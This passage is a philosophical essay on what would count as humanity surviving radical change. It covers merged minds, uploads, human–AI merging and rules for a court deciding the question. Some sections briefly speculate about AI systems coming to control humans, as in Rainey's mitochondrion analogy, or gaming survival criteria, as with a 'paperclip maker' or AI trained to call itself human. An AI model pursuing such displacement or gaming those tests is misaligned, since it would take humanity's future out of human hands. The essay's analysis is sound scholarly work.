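Experiments have covered only the beginning of the communication stage. In BrainNet, presented in 2019, two people watched a game like Tetris while sensors on their scalps picked up whether they wanted to rotate the falling block. A magnetic stimulator passed each decision, as a yes or a no, to the brain of a third person, who couldn't see the screen and made the final choice. The two senders could then correct a mistake in a second round.

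In early 2023, Lyreskog and colleagues acknowledged that this was perhaps still an age of connected minds rather than collective ones. Brain implants have many more channels than BrainNet, but Neuralink's first human implant, placed in January 2024, has 1,024 electrodes. Even a million connections would require nearly a thousand such implants.

### The Hogan twins

The nearest actual case is Krista and Tatiana Hogan, Canadian sisters born in 2006 with their heads joined. The New York Times' *Could Conjoined Twins Share a Mind?* puts the frequency of twins joined at the head at one in 2.5 million, and only a fraction survive. The Hogans are much rarer because a strand of tissue appears to connect their brains at the thalamus, a hub for signals from most of the senses.

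In *A Case of Shared Consciousness*, the philosopher Cochrane (2020) collected reports by journalists and documentary makers about the sisters Tatiana and Krista. With her own eyes covered, Tatiana can describe what Krista's eyes see, and Krista can describe what one of Tatiana's eyes sees. Each can tell where someone is touching the other. Tatiana can move Krista's right arm, and Krista can move Tatiana's left leg. The sisters say they talk to each other in their heads, though their mother told the Canadian magazine Maclean's that this ability seemed to come and go after a seizure.

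Yet everyone who knows them treats them as two people. They have different personalities, they fight, and one can sleep while the other is awake. One likes ketchup and the other can't stand it, though she can taste it when her sister eats it (reports differ on which is which). After Tatiana fell off a sledge, Krista said she had felt the fall but it hadn't hurt her.

Cochrane considers whether the sisters have one consciousness, two separate ones, or two that overlap. He thinks overlap is most likely. A single sensation would then belong to both girls, as the same D can belong to a major chord and a minor one. He admits that their behavior can't prove this, because signals crossing the bridge might cause a similar but separate sensation in each brain. His argument also assumes that the brain produces each conscious content in a particular place. As of 2020, no scientist had published a thorough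 first-hand study of the twins. He suggests asking them to agree silently on a number up to 1,000 and then say it aloud at the same moment.

If Cochrane is right, two people can share sight, touch and some inner speech without becoming one person. There would also be cases between two minds and one, so a merger need not have a precise moment at which the second mind disappears. Philosophers similarly disagree about patients with a severed corpus callosum. Some think these patients have one stream of consciousness, some think they have two, and others think they have one that is only partly unified. The twins' brains grew up connected, so their case is a limited guide to what would happen if adults merged.

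### Parfit on fusion

In a 1971 paper, Parfit imagines two people whose bodies grow into one while they are unconscious. The one person who wakes up can seem to remember living both lives, so no memories need be lost. But the original two had different desires and intentions, and these have to combine somehow.

Some of the two people's desires are compatible. If one likes the architect Palladio and means to visit Venice, and the other likes the painter Giotto and means to visit Padua, the merged person can have both tastes and make both trips. Other desires conflict. In Parfit's example, he hates red hair and always votes Labour, while the person he fuses with loves red hair and always votes Conservative. If these attitudes are equally strong, they cancel out, and the merged person is a floating voter with no opinion about red hair. If one is stronger, it survives in a weaker form.

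Parfit grants that calling fusion death would be less absurd than calling division death, because the person who wakes up isn't wholly like either original. But people welcome treatments that change some of their traits, and he thinks only the very self-satisfied would call that dying. He also compares fusion to marriage, since two people could choose each other carefully, perhaps after a trial, so that few of their traits would have to cancel out. He concludes that fusion is neither clearly survival nor clearly a failure to survive, and that what matters in survival can therefore come in degrees.

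The philosopher Pruss (2018) sets out three options for anyone who wants a definite answer about identity when two people fuse. The first is that one of them continues and nobody can know which, but this requires a fact about identity deeper than any fact about memories, brains and bodies. The second is that there was only one person all along, in two places. Whether two strangers on a train are now two people would then depend on whether they fuse next year, which Pruss considers plainly wrong. The remaining option is that both people cease to exist and a new person begins.

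David Lewis's approach to division offers another answer, that everyone who fuses survives and shares a single mind from then on. Each group of 10,000 would still contain 10,000 people, but they would share every thought. It is hard to see what this preserves besides the number of people.

Sotala and Valpola find the same disagreement among theories of psychological continuity. If Albert and Bob merge into "Albob", some theories count Albob as both of them, while those that allow only one earlier person to continue as Albob may count him as someone new. They add that Albob may well feel like both.

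Parfit's answer, that each person partly survives, is the most believable one when two well-matched people merge, but much less of each person would survive in a merger of 10,000. Suppose all the members are for or against something with equal strength, and their views are as random as coin tosses. The two sides would typically differ by about 100 people, so the merged mind would lean one way with about 1% of the strength that each member felt. Ann's memories might all survive, but if the mind recalled one memory a minute, drawing evenly on its members, it would recall one of hers about once a week.

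Desires that nearly everyone has would hardly weaken. The merged mind would still want to avoid pain and want its children to be safe. So fusion on this scale would preserve much of what people have in common but very little of what made each person different. The resulting mind could be recognizably human even if it was hard to say that any particular human had survived in it.

### The group of 10,000, step by step

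The table follows one group through the four stages, assuming that the engineers increase the connections slowly.

| Stage | Descent | Psychological continuity | Gradual change | Human values | Self-identification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast communication | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Shared memories | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Joint decisions | Pass | Pass, less strongly | Pass | Pass | Pass, on weaker evidence |
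| A single subject | Pass | Partial | Pass | Depends on how it treats others | Pass, but members can't recognize one another |

By the criterion of biological descent, humanity survives every stage of merging, because every body has human parents. The fact that the answer never changes is a reason to distrust the criterion here. If children keep joining the group as old members die, a single mind could last for thousands of years, replacing its bodies much as a body replaces its cells. Cells from Henrietta Lacks, an American who died of cancer in 1951, still divide in laboratories around the world. They descend from her in an unbroken line, but nobody thinks humanity could survive in them alone. Descent matters because descendants are usually people, and it is doubtful that the bodies in the last stage still are.

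Psychological continuity holds through the first two stages, although shared memories make it harder to tell whose past is whose. Someone who remembers a wedding would have to work out whether it was their own. Continuity weakens when the group begins to decide jointly, because Ann's intentions then lead to action only if they remain after being combined with everyone else's. In the last stage, no member is identical with the merged mind under a theory that requires a one-to-one relation, but under Parfit's theory each member partly survives.

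Whether a merger counts as gradual depends on how quickly engineers connect the minds, not on the stage it has reached. If they add a thousandth of the connections each month, the merger takes more than 80 years and no single month makes much difference. If people join an existing merged mind one at a time, each addition barely changes a group of 5,000 but is an enormous change for the person joining.

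It is doubtful whether a merged mind has human values only when its members have become a single subject. Such a mind could have all its members' curiosity and love of music. But a short list of human concerns would also include love for one's kin and some empathy for outsiders, and most of the people the members loved might now be parts of the same mind. Whether it still had human values would depend on how it treated the other 799,999 minds, and whether it could still care about any of them for their own sake.

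Self-identification starts to lose its value as evidence once merged minds make decisions jointly. If a group of 10,000 decides what all its members will say, their statements that they are human are worth no more than one witness's testimony. A group that had fully merged into a single subject could still sincerely claim the human past as its own, since it would remember much of it. Mutual recognition would remain possible between groups, but not within them.

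Four of the five criteria thus give much the same answer before and after the members stop being separate, and the fifth, psychological continuity, changes only gradually. Yet most people would regard the loss of separate minds as the most important change. Perhaps humanity must also consist of many separate individuals to survive.

### Whether humanity has to be many

Much of human life, including love, forgiveness and argument, requires other people. Politics exists because people who want different things have to live together, and a person can consent only to what another person proposes. Disagreement is also useful, because someone who thinks differently can notice a mistake everyone else has made.

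Much of ordinary morality also depends on people being separate from one another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity and Ethics* describes a common view that a burden may be traded for a benefit within one person's life, but not between different people's lives. A man may accept pain at the dentist today to avoid toothache next month, but he may not inflict pain on his neighbor to avoid it. If a merged mind gave up one of its bodies to save the other 9,999, it would be more like a patient losing a finger than a crowd sacrificing a stranger, because the burden and the benefit would fall on the same person.

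Danaher and Petersen reply that the value of intimacy is a reason to favour merging. They argue that lovers and close friends try to get past the barriers between them, and that nothing in the logic of intimacy limits how far they should go. This doesn't seem right. A woman who wants her husband to understand her wants to be understood by someone other than herself. If the two of them became one mind, it would understand both of their pasts, but she would no longer have his company.

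Their other arguments are better. Separateness may be an accident of biology, since each brain sits in its own skull and has to steer its own body. They point out that Christine Korsgaard and Tim Christie, two philosophers who defend separate agency on roughly these grounds, both allow that technology could change the facts. They also note that the moral importance of the individual is a fairly recent and local idea, and that Buddhists have long denied that there is a lasting self.

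But the history concerns how much people valued individuals, not whether separate individuals existed. Ancient Greeks who put family and city first were still separate people who disagreed about what the city should do. Doubts about a lasting self don't settle the question either. The philosopher Galen Strawson, whom Danaher and Petersen cite, says he experiences himself as a series of short-lived selves, but each of those selves is still distinct from other people.

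Danaher and Petersen suggest that a hivemind might simply be a larger individual, to which the values of individual life could transfer. If so, 8 billion people who merged in groups of 10,000 would still form a large population of 800,000 minds, which could befriend one another, hold elections and refuse each other's proposals. They would therefore meet a requirement that humanity consist of many separate individuals, unless it also required one mind for each body. Groups of a million would leave 8,000 minds, and a single group would leave one mind with no others to befriend or disagree with.

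It is also doubtful that humanity requires more than one person. If a plague killed everyone except one woman, she would still be human, even without relationships or politics, and humanity would not be extinct until she died. So the requirement seems to fit a promise that humanity will last better than a definition of humanity. People who make that promise presumably mean that there will continue to be multiple people, and a single everlasting mind would not fulfill it.

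Whether members can leave matters more than how many minds there are. Sotala and Valpola think cutting a direct link might restore two minds, each without access to what the other knew, but they leave open whether splitting would do serious damage after a certain stage. The merger would only have interrupted Ann's separate existence if she could disconnect and resume her own life, but would have ended it permanently if she couldn't. Danaher and Petersen compare joining a hivemind that dissolves its members to voluntary euthanasia, because both result in the death of the self, although parts of the member would live on in the hivemind. They advise people to try milder forms first.

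Competition could make that advice hard to follow. Selection could fill a population with uploads willing to give up their friends for work, and Sotala and Valpola argue that it could also favor uploads who don't mind losing their identity in a merger. Everyone who merged might agree to it, but by then the people who would have refused would be a tiny minority.

### Merging with AI

Some people hope that humans could merge with AI systems instead of being replaced by them. Scott Alexander argues on Astral Codex Ten that this won't happen by default, for three reasons. First, humans have never merged with their tools. Surgeons could implant a gun in someone's arm, but it would be a terrible idea. Second, merging with AI is much harder than putting a calculator in someone's head, because it would require rewiring the whole brain, until it was unclear in what sense the brain was still that person's.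 Third, the mixed mind would soon be worse than an AI system alone, as happened in chess. For about ten years after the computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, teams of grandmasters and chess programs could beat programs alone, but now the human adds nothing.

The point about tools is too sweeping. A cochlear implant sends signals straight into the auditory nerve, and many deaf people have been glad to have one. But by restoring hearing, it gives them something no handheld device can, which is seldom true of enhancements for healthy people. The chess example is more worrying. If the human part slows the whole down, competition will favor mixed minds that rely on it less and less. The example doesn't rule out merging, and Alexander expects that a few eccentric rich people might eventually do it.

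Humans and AI might merge without surgery. In *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, the evolutionary biologist Rainey (2026) asks when they would become one unit of evolution, as two ancient microbes did when they formed the first complex cell. He calls such a merger autogenic when the new part originates within the lineage that absorbs it, as AI did within the human lineage.

On Rainey's account, the combination of human and AI must itself reproduce. It isn't enough for people to depend on AI, or for AI to influence who has children. Pairings of humans and AI must differ from one another, children must inherit the kind of pairing their parents had, and some kinds must leave more descendants than others. AI systems that reproduced on their own could meet these conditions by forming lasting partnerships with people, as symbiotic species do. In Rainey's simplest example, social institutions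 give every child an AI system derived from the ones the parents used. The device need not touch the brain, because the rule for passing it to the child is what matters. Rainey's earlier draft adds that selection could act on the pair as a unit if children came to need the AI for normal development.

Suppose two kinds of pairing start out equally common, and one leaves 10% more children in each generation. After ten generations, that kind makes up about 72% of the population. Selection would have favored whatever the AI systems in those pairings did to raise the birth rate, whether or not anyone liked it.

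Rainey warns that the partner that starts such a union may not end up in charge. One of the two microbes gave rise to the cell's nucleus, and the other became the mitochondrion, which supplies energy but has lost most of its genes and works under the nucleus's control. Humans could end up in the mitochondrion's position, controlled by AI even though they invented it.

Rainey's unit of evolution is not a single subject of experience. Each person in such a lineage might have a private mind and disagree with others, as people do now. Someone could therefore belong to a merged lineage without having merged with anyone in the sense that Parfit or Danaher and Petersen discuss.

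### How much has to be human

The share of human tissue in a merged mind is the wrong test of whether it counts as surviving humanity. Sotala and Valpola imagine an exocortex that could gradually take over the work of an aging brain. If people can survive gradual uploading, this person would survive with no human tissue left. A healthy brain attached to an AI system that overruled all its wishes would supply plenty of human tissue but have no control over what the merged mind did.

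A better question is whose aims govern the merged mind. By Parfit's rule for fusion, if Ann wants to spend the afternoon with her daughter and the AI wants five times as strongly to keep working, the fused mind works. Engineers could estimate each side's influence by asking how many choices would change if that side were replaced. If replacing the AI with a different system would change 600 of the mind's next 1,000 choices, while replacing Ann with Bob would change 10, Ann would seem to contribute very little. But Ann and Bob may want most of the same things, so the engineers should also check how often the mind does what Ann would have chosen by herself.

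There is no particular percentage at which a mixed mind stops being human, just as there is no particular edit at which descendants redesigned over forty generations do. But a society could reasonably insist that the human part be able to change the outcome of decisions that matter to it, and to leave the merger.

People in the position of Rainey's mitochondria might fail both conditions and still be human, as enslaved people always were. Their subjection would be a terrible wrong, but humanity would not have ended. The outcome would be different if selection then removed every ability the AI could supply, as it removed most of the mitochondrion's genes. Biologically human parents might then keep having biologically human children who couldn't reason or form attachments without the AI. To find out whether that was happening, a court would have to test what the human members could still do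 with the AI switched off.

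## Combining the criteria into a usable rule

None of the five criteria works well in every case. The table compares their results and includes a row for ordinary people living in 2200, because a rule that excluded them would be useless.

| Later beings | Biological descent | Psychological continuity | Gradual change | Human values | Self-identification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people in 2200 | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass | Pass |
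| Uploads | Pass only if people survive the scan | Pass if conscious | Fail, unless engineers replace neurons one at a time | Pass at first, if conscious | Pass |
| Merged minds | Pass | Partial | Pass if engineers add connections slowly | Depends on how they treat each other | Pass, on weak evidence |
| Heavily modified descendants | Pass | Fail | Pass | Depends on the edits | Probably pass |
| AI systems trained on human culture | Fail | Fail | Pass if they take over slowly | Pass if they really care | Pass if developers train them to |

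Only descent and psychological continuity exclude the AI systems, because both require a link to particular people who lived before the change. Developers could arrange for AI systems to meet the other three criteria. But descent and continuity give different results in many of the other cases. Continuity gives the same result for an edited child as for an unedited one, and a merged group meets the descent criterion whatever has happened to its members' minds.

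The verdicts on uploads also depend partly on the same question, whether uploads are conscious. If they aren't, they fail on continuity, on descent (because no one survived the scan) and arguably on values. A court that simply counted passes and failures would count the doubt about consciousness three times.

### Requiring every test

If a rule required all five criteria, humanity would count as extinct once the last person alive at the time of the promise had died. Anyone who wants a demanding rule therefore has to choose more carefully which criteria to require.

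Finneron-Burns has the fullest view of this kind. She defines humanity as human bodies with reason, culture and flourishing, and all four are necessary. Uploads might think, compose music and flourish, but they would have no human bodies, so humanity would be extinct in a world of eight billion uploads. She adds that, on her account, intelligent life continuing without humans is no better than humans going extinct.

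She accepts that anyone who insists on bodies has to explain why they matter, and she relies on Bernard Williams's distinction between what matters to the cosmos and what matters to us. In *The Human Prejudice*, Williams argues that nothing is important from the point of view of the cosmos, because there is no such point of view. People who despair at humanity's smallness and people who thought it was the center of creation both mistakenly imagine a cosmic test that humanity could pass or fail. Things can still be important to someone, and humans are important to humans.

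Critics call favoring humans a prejudice like racism, but Williams thinks the two work differently. When racists had to defend themselves, they seldom cited race alone, and instead made false claims about intelligence or character. People who hear that there are human beings in a burning building, by contrast, send help for that reason alone. Critics who would rather rely on self-awareness or rationality also have to explain why those properties matter. If they say that people value them, people value humanity too. If they say that a universe containing them is simply better, they are again relying on cosmic importance.

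Sauchelli objects that kinship with human bodies needs a sufficiently strong justification before it should guide practical choices, such as which policies to adopt. A set of course notes, *Bernard Williams, The “Human Prejudice” (“privilege”)*, raises a similar objection that if favoring humans is a form of group loyalty, we need to know which group loyalties are acceptable and which are blameworthy. Williams himself mentions the lies and violence that often accompany loyalty to an ethnic group.

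The best reply is Grau's argument in *A Sensible Speciesism?* (2016) that many people's concern for humanity is at least as basic as any value they could use to justify it, so we shouldn't be surprised when attempts to justify it run out. That seems good enough for a promise, because people who promise each other that humanity will continue are entitled to mean the humanity they care about. It is less clearly good enough for a prohibition, since a dying man who wants to upload himself can fairly ask for a better reason than other people's attachment to bodies. Sauchelli's objection still has force in that case.

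Grau's defense of Williams also weakens the case for requiring human bodies. The bioethicist Julian Savulescu imagines people discovering that half the human population is made of silicon instead of carbon. He thinks they wouldn't be much bothered, and infers that species membership doesn't matter to them. Grau agrees about the reaction but concludes that the everyday idea of a human being was never about chemistry or genes, so the silicon people would still be human. If so, uploads can't be excluded from kinship merely because of their material. But the silicon people have faces, childhoods and marriages, and people might feel much less kinship with an upload that had none of these.

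The flourishing requirement is harder to defend. Under this definition, if a tyranny made everyone miserable for a century and then collapsed, humanity would have gone extinct and come back. Worse, a court that had declared humanity extinct would have no guarantee left to enforce for the people still suffering.

### Accepting any one test

A rule that accepted later beings if they met any one criterion would admit the worst case for each. Henrietta Lacks's cells would qualify by descent, a paperclip maker that replaced human traits one at a time would qualify by gradual change, and peaceful aliens who had learned to love Bach would qualify by values. An engineer who wanted a favorable verdict would only have to meet the easiest criterion.

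Suppose each of the five criteria gives the right answer 80% of the time and their mistakes are independent. If passing any one criterion were enough, a population that had replaced humanity would count as surviving humanity 67% of the time. If all five were required, that population would pass only about three times in 10,000, but a population that had continued humanity would fail 67% of the time. The real criteria share some of their mistakes, which would lower both 67% figures, but neither rule looks attractive.

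An either/or rule is safer if its options are narrow. Sauchelli's category H, which admits only organisms, is one example. It meets his demand that a definition of "us" include some of our descendants and exclude dangerous AI, but it also excludes uploads.

### Scores, requirements and evidence

A weighted score could count AI systems as surviving humanity but exclude the children of human parents. Suppose each criterion is worth 20 points and the pass mark is 60. AI systems that took over slowly, cared about music and each other, and called themselves human would score 60 and pass. If parents redesigned all their children in a single generation, and those children loved their families but disowned the human past, they would get 20 points for descent and 20 for values, and fail.

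Different weights could reverse both verdicts, but a score would still let a large amount of one thing compensate for the total absence of another. Uploads with no conscious experience shouldn't be able to compensate for that lack by honoring old treaties.

It makes more sense to give the criteria different jobs. A rule of this kind could have two requirements:

- Link: later beings must descend from humans or continue the mental lives of particular humans.
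- Concern: they must care about a short list of things, such as their families and the suffering of outsiders, or be capable of coming to care about them.

Gradual change would then be a safeguard that gives people time to object, and self-identification would be evidence of whether the requirements are met. Ordinary people in 2200 pass. Uploads pass if they are conscious, and heavily modified descendants pass unless the edits removed their ability to care. The AI systems fail, however kind they are, because they have no link to humanity. Merged groups pass if they still care about one another, though a society that also wanted many separate individuals would have to add that requirement.

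The digital minds that uploads create are a problem for this rule because they have neither kind of link. The society could extend the link to minds that uploads raise as their own children. But a family that raised an AI system at home could then make the same claim, and a company might do so too by describing its training process as an upbringing.

The rule must also specify how many of the later beings need the link. If one conscious upload lived among ten billion AI systems, at least one human would arguably still exist. But the guarantee was also a promise that humanity would not be replaced, and hardly anyone would think that promise had been kept.

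### Deciding under uncertainty

A court applying even a good rule might not know whether uploads are conscious or whether generation 40 can still love. It has to weigh the two mistakes it could make. Let p be the probability that a transformation is survival, A the cost of false acceptance and R the cost of false refusal. Accepting is a mistake only if the transformation isn't survival, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × A. The expected cost of refusing is p × R. Accepting is therefore the better choice only when

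p > A / (A + R).

If A is 100 and R is 10, the threshold is 100/110, or about 91%.

Lawyers and doctors use the same reasoning. Koppl (2018) describes a rule from a 1968 article by John Kaplan, under which a jury should convict only if the expected harm of acquittal exceeds the expected benefit. The eighteenth-century jurist William Blackstone wrote that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. *The Difference between Blackstone-Like Error Ratios and Probabilistic Standards of Proof* (1996) notes that many people take this to mean jurors should be at least 91% certain before they convict.

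Nobody can measure A and R for the loss of humanity, but we can use the formula to calculate, from a probability, how large one would have to be relative to the other to justify acting. *From pre-test and post-test probabilities to medical decision making* (Nixon, Momotaz and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a woman who has bacteria in her urine but no symptoms, and about a 6% chance of developing them. Antibiotics make sense only if failing to treat her would be at least 16 times as bad as treating her unnecessarily. A doctor can often judge that without putting a number on how bad either mistake would be.

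A court that gave uploading a 60% chance of being survival should accept it only if wrongly accepting it would be less than 1.5 times as bad as wrongly refusing it. Anyone who thinks losing humanity is far worse than missing out on uploading can refuse without further analysis.

### Whether the costs can be compared

Some people would say that nothing could compensate for the loss of humanity. Taken literally, this makes A infinite and the threshold 100%. The court would have to refuse anything with the slightest chance of ending humanity, including a vaccine with a one-in-a-trillion chance of sterilizing everyone. Supporters of transformation could likewise call R infinite if, as Bostrom has suggested, permanently ruling out any change to human biology would itself be an existential catastrophe. With both values infinite, the formula would give no answer.

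If the costs are finite, people can agree on all the facts and still disagree about A. Finneron-Burns would presumably set it as high for a world of thriving machines as for an empty planet. Someone who thought thriving successors would be nearly as good as humans might set it at 2, which lowers the threshold to 17%. The value of the successors therefore affects the cost of a wrong verdict but doesn't settle the verdict.

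How bad each error is also depends on the alternative. *The Difference between Blackstone-Like Error Ratios and Probabilistic Standards of Proof* explains that the threshold depends on differences between outcomes, because utility has no natural zero. A is therefore how much worse it would be to accept a transformation that isn't survival than to refuse it. If the air were becoming unbreathable and everyone would die within ten years anyway, refusing would save very little, so A would be small.

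The simple formula treats every false acceptance as equally bad. *The threshold model revisited*, a paper on medical treatment, distinguishes the standard case from one in which probabilities and utilities depend on each other. Uploading resembles the second case, because the way it fails affects how bad the failure is.

Suppose a court thinks there is a 90% chance that uploading is survival. If the other 10% is entirely the chance that uploads aren't conscious, which would be a loss of 100, accepting has an expected loss of 10 and refusing has an expected loss of 9, so the court should refuse. If half of that 10% is instead the chance that uploads are conscious strangers with dead people's memories, which would be a loss of 40, the expected loss from accepting falls to 7 and the court should accept, even though the probability of survival is still 90%.

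Under a 91% threshold, the ratio of false refusals to false acceptances depends on the cases courts face, so it won't necessarily be ten to one. For example, courts on 100 planets might each have to judge one transformation, knowing how many of the 100 are survival but not which ones. If 92 are, every court accepts, which produces eight false acceptances and no false refusals. If only 90 are, every court refuses, which produces 90 false refusals and no false acceptances. Humanity might also face this decision only once, so it couldn't count on its mistakes averaging out.

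### Keeping some people unmodified

False acceptance would do much less harm if a self-sustaining population of unmodified people remained, because humanity would continue in them. If A falls to 5 and R stays at 10, the threshold drops to 5/15, or about 33%.

That is low enough to change the decision, given current philosophical opinion. If a court counted only the philosophers in the PhilPapers survey who favored either survival or death, and treated their split as a probability, uploading would have a 34% chance of being survival, far short of 91% but just above 33%. This estimate is rough and depends on how the court treats the undecided philosophers.

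Setting A at 5 also leaves out the people who would die if the scan turned out to be fatal. If they understood the risk and chose it freely, the risk was arguably theirs to take. But if employers hired only uploads, many people would upload under pressure, and A should be higher.

The 33% threshold assumes that the unmodified population will last. If it later disappeared, the loss from a false acceptance would return to 100. The table shows how the threshold changes with the chance of that happening.

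| Chance that the unmodified population disappears | Average value of A | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5 | 33% |
| 10% | 14.5 | 59% |
| 25% | 28.75 | 74% |
| 50% | 52.5 | 84% |

An unmodified population could disappear without anyone harming it. Suppose it starts at ten million and has just enough children to replace itself, but 5% of each generation leaves to be modified. After 40 generations, about 1.3 million people would remain. To stay the same size, the population would need about 5% more births in every generation. Its government might be tempted to close the border instead, but that would imprison anyone who wanted to leave.

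*Sanctuary for Humans* proposes reserving the Earth, or the whole Solar System, for humans forever. It argues mainly that people can't think clearly about whether a very different future might be better while they feel their survival is at stake. With a guaranteed home, they could consider the rest of the universe more calmly. Even reserving the whole Solar System would set aside only one star system out of perhaps a septillion.

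That is a good argument for a sanctuary, and providing one would mean giving up little. But the posthumans around it would eventually be far more powerful than its residents, and even kind posthumans might not leave them alone. Williams imagines benevolent aliens who have found that too much attachment to one's own species or culture makes societies unstable. They would painlessly rid humans of their prejudices and some of their cultural peculiarities. Posthumans could come to the same view of an old-fashioned population on valuable land.

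Survival alone would not be enough, either. Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish biological survival, the capacity to sustain a civilization and meaningful human agency, and note that people could survive without any real influence over their collective future. Sauchelli cites a definition under which humanity fails to survive if it loses its autonomy. If that is right, keeping people in a comfortable reserve under someone else's control would not satisfy the guarantee. A court should use the lower threshold only if the unmodified population has its own territory and laws, and some means of defending them.

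### Three designs

A society could combine these criteria into a strict biological rule, one that permits transformation as long as unmodified humans continue to exist, or one that postpones deciding whether transformed descendants count as surviving humanity.

| Design | If everyone uploads | Main risk | Easiest way to game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict biological rule | Humanity has ended | A false refusal that lasts forever | Keep a few people alive, or merge minds and leave the bodies unaltered |
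| Unmodified humans must continue | Breaks the rule | The unmodified population loses its freedom | Weaken that population until it exists only on paper |
| Postponed verdict | Not allowed yet | The delay never ends | Make small changes until no choice is left |

Under the strict biological rule, humanity survives only if *Homo sapiens* does. A court could check this with the interbreeding test, using the generation that made the promise as the standard. The test is clear and hard to fake, but it covers only bodies. A government could satisfy it by keeping 50 people in a compound while machines took over everything else, or by merging eight billion people into one mind without altering their genes. For as long as the guarantee lasted, the rule would also exclude a redesigned population that reasoned, loved and remembered its ancestors.

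One rule permits transformation as long as unmodified humans continue. If unmodified people are free and doing well, humanity has survived by the species test, by descent, by Finneron-Burns's definition and by Bostrom's, so there is no need to settle first whether uploads count. Critch and Krueger similarly suggest that people might find it easier to agree on the general goal of avoiding every scenario that could count as human extinction than on what would benefit humanity.

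Unlike mutual recognition, the design also gives the transformed majority a reason to keep the holdouts alive, because the majority would lose its permission to go further if the holdouts died out. The same incentive might tempt the majority to stop holdouts from leaving, so the rule would have to protect their right to leave as well as their right to stay.

The society would also have to define "unmodified". If a hearing implant disqualified someone, the unmodified population would soon be tiny. If people were disqualified only when they became a new species, the majority could alter the holdouts too and still claim to follow the rule. A sensible definition would allow treatments that restore ordinary human abilities, and it would require the group to be able to live, reason and have children without help from the transformed.

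This design doesn't cover the case where every unmodified person freely decides to upload. The society would then have to force some of them to stay unmodified or finally decide whether uploads count as surviving humanity.

The guarantee could forbid any step that left no unmodified humans, without ruling on whether the transformed are human. This rule would follow the approach of Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), which argues that society should aim for a good intermediate state without settling on a final destination, much as a teenager who doesn't know what to do with their life can still get an education. Such a state might keep many futures possible, help people reflect on their values and let better arguments win over time. One version is the "long reflection", a stable period in which people would debate what kind of future to pursue.

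Waiting is worthwhile if people are likely to learn something. Suppose the probability of survival is 80%, the loss from wrongly accepting (A) is 100, and the loss from wrongly refusing (R) is 10. Accepting then has an expected loss of 20, and refusing has an expected loss of 8. If a 50-year delay adds a loss of 1 and is certain to reveal the answer, waiting is much better than either. If the answer is uncertain to emerge, waiting is still better than refusing as long as the chance of an answer is above one in eight. The chance of learning whether uploads are conscious may be small.

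Robin Hanson objects to the long reflection as a whole. In extracts quoted in *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection*, he points out that many small, ordinary choices add up within decades to changes that are extremely hard to reverse. Preventing such changes for centuries would take coordination strong enough to be called "world government". People might also grow so used to a static world that they saw it as ideal, and it might last forever if a small group could veto any proposal to end it.

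Hanson's objection about coordination is strong against a plan to stop nearly all irreversible change, but weaker against a rule that prevents only the loss of the last unmodified population, because cities, languages and customs could keep changing. His point about small choices still applies, because unmodified people could upload a few at a time until none were left, without any single year's uploads looking like a decision to end the population. The rule therefore needs to require a review of further departures once the unmodified population falls to a set minimum, which must be high enough for the population to recover.

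Another objection in the same discussion is that centuries of reflection might be too slow to matter, because AI and brain emulation could transform the world first. That is a good reason to set up basic protections early and leave the philosophy for later.

### Who decides and who may amend

Everyone who might decide which descendants count as surviving humanity has a stake in the answer. Uploads want a court to recognize them, while unmodified people may want to keep control of land or votes. A joint vote wouldn't solve this, since its result could depend on which groups were already allowed to vote.

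One way to reduce the problem is to set the threshold before any particular group applies. The US Supreme Court took a similar view in 1982, holding that courts should set standards of proof in advance, for the general run of cases. People today could write down which links and concerns they require, and how sure a court must be, before any uploads exist to lobby for a lower threshold. Later courts would decide only questions of fact, such as whether a population can still form attachments, and uploads and modified people could give evidence without judging their own status.

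Williams's story about the aliens is a reason not to leave everything to a joint court. Humans and aliens might find moral principles they could all accept, but those principles might not protect human peculiarities, or even allow them. If uploads and unmodified people had to decide together using only the principles they shared, the unmodified might lose what the guarantee was meant to protect. Basic rights to land, children and separate lives should therefore not depend on a joint court's approval.

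A definition that nobody could amend would preserve any mistakes in it, as a guarantee written in 1500 would have. But if each generation could amend it by a simple majority, the definition would become a moving baseline. A reasonable middle course is to require the same amendment to pass in three successive generations and to apply only to transformations that haven't happened yet. No government could then eliminate humanity's unmodified population and afterwards change the definition so that the result counted as survival.

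Courts should also keep the original definition and report a verdict under both the original and the amended version. In 2600, for example, they might find that humanity had survived by the amended definition but not by the original. Citizens would then know how far the meaning had changed.

The unmodified population probably needs a veto over some amendments, because a bad one would hurt it first. But if ten million unmodified people lived among nine billion transformed ones, a tiny minority would hold the veto, which is close to what Hanson warned about. The veto should therefore cover only the unmodified population's own territory, freedom and means of survival. The ten million could then protect their land but couldn't stop the nine billion from changing themselves.
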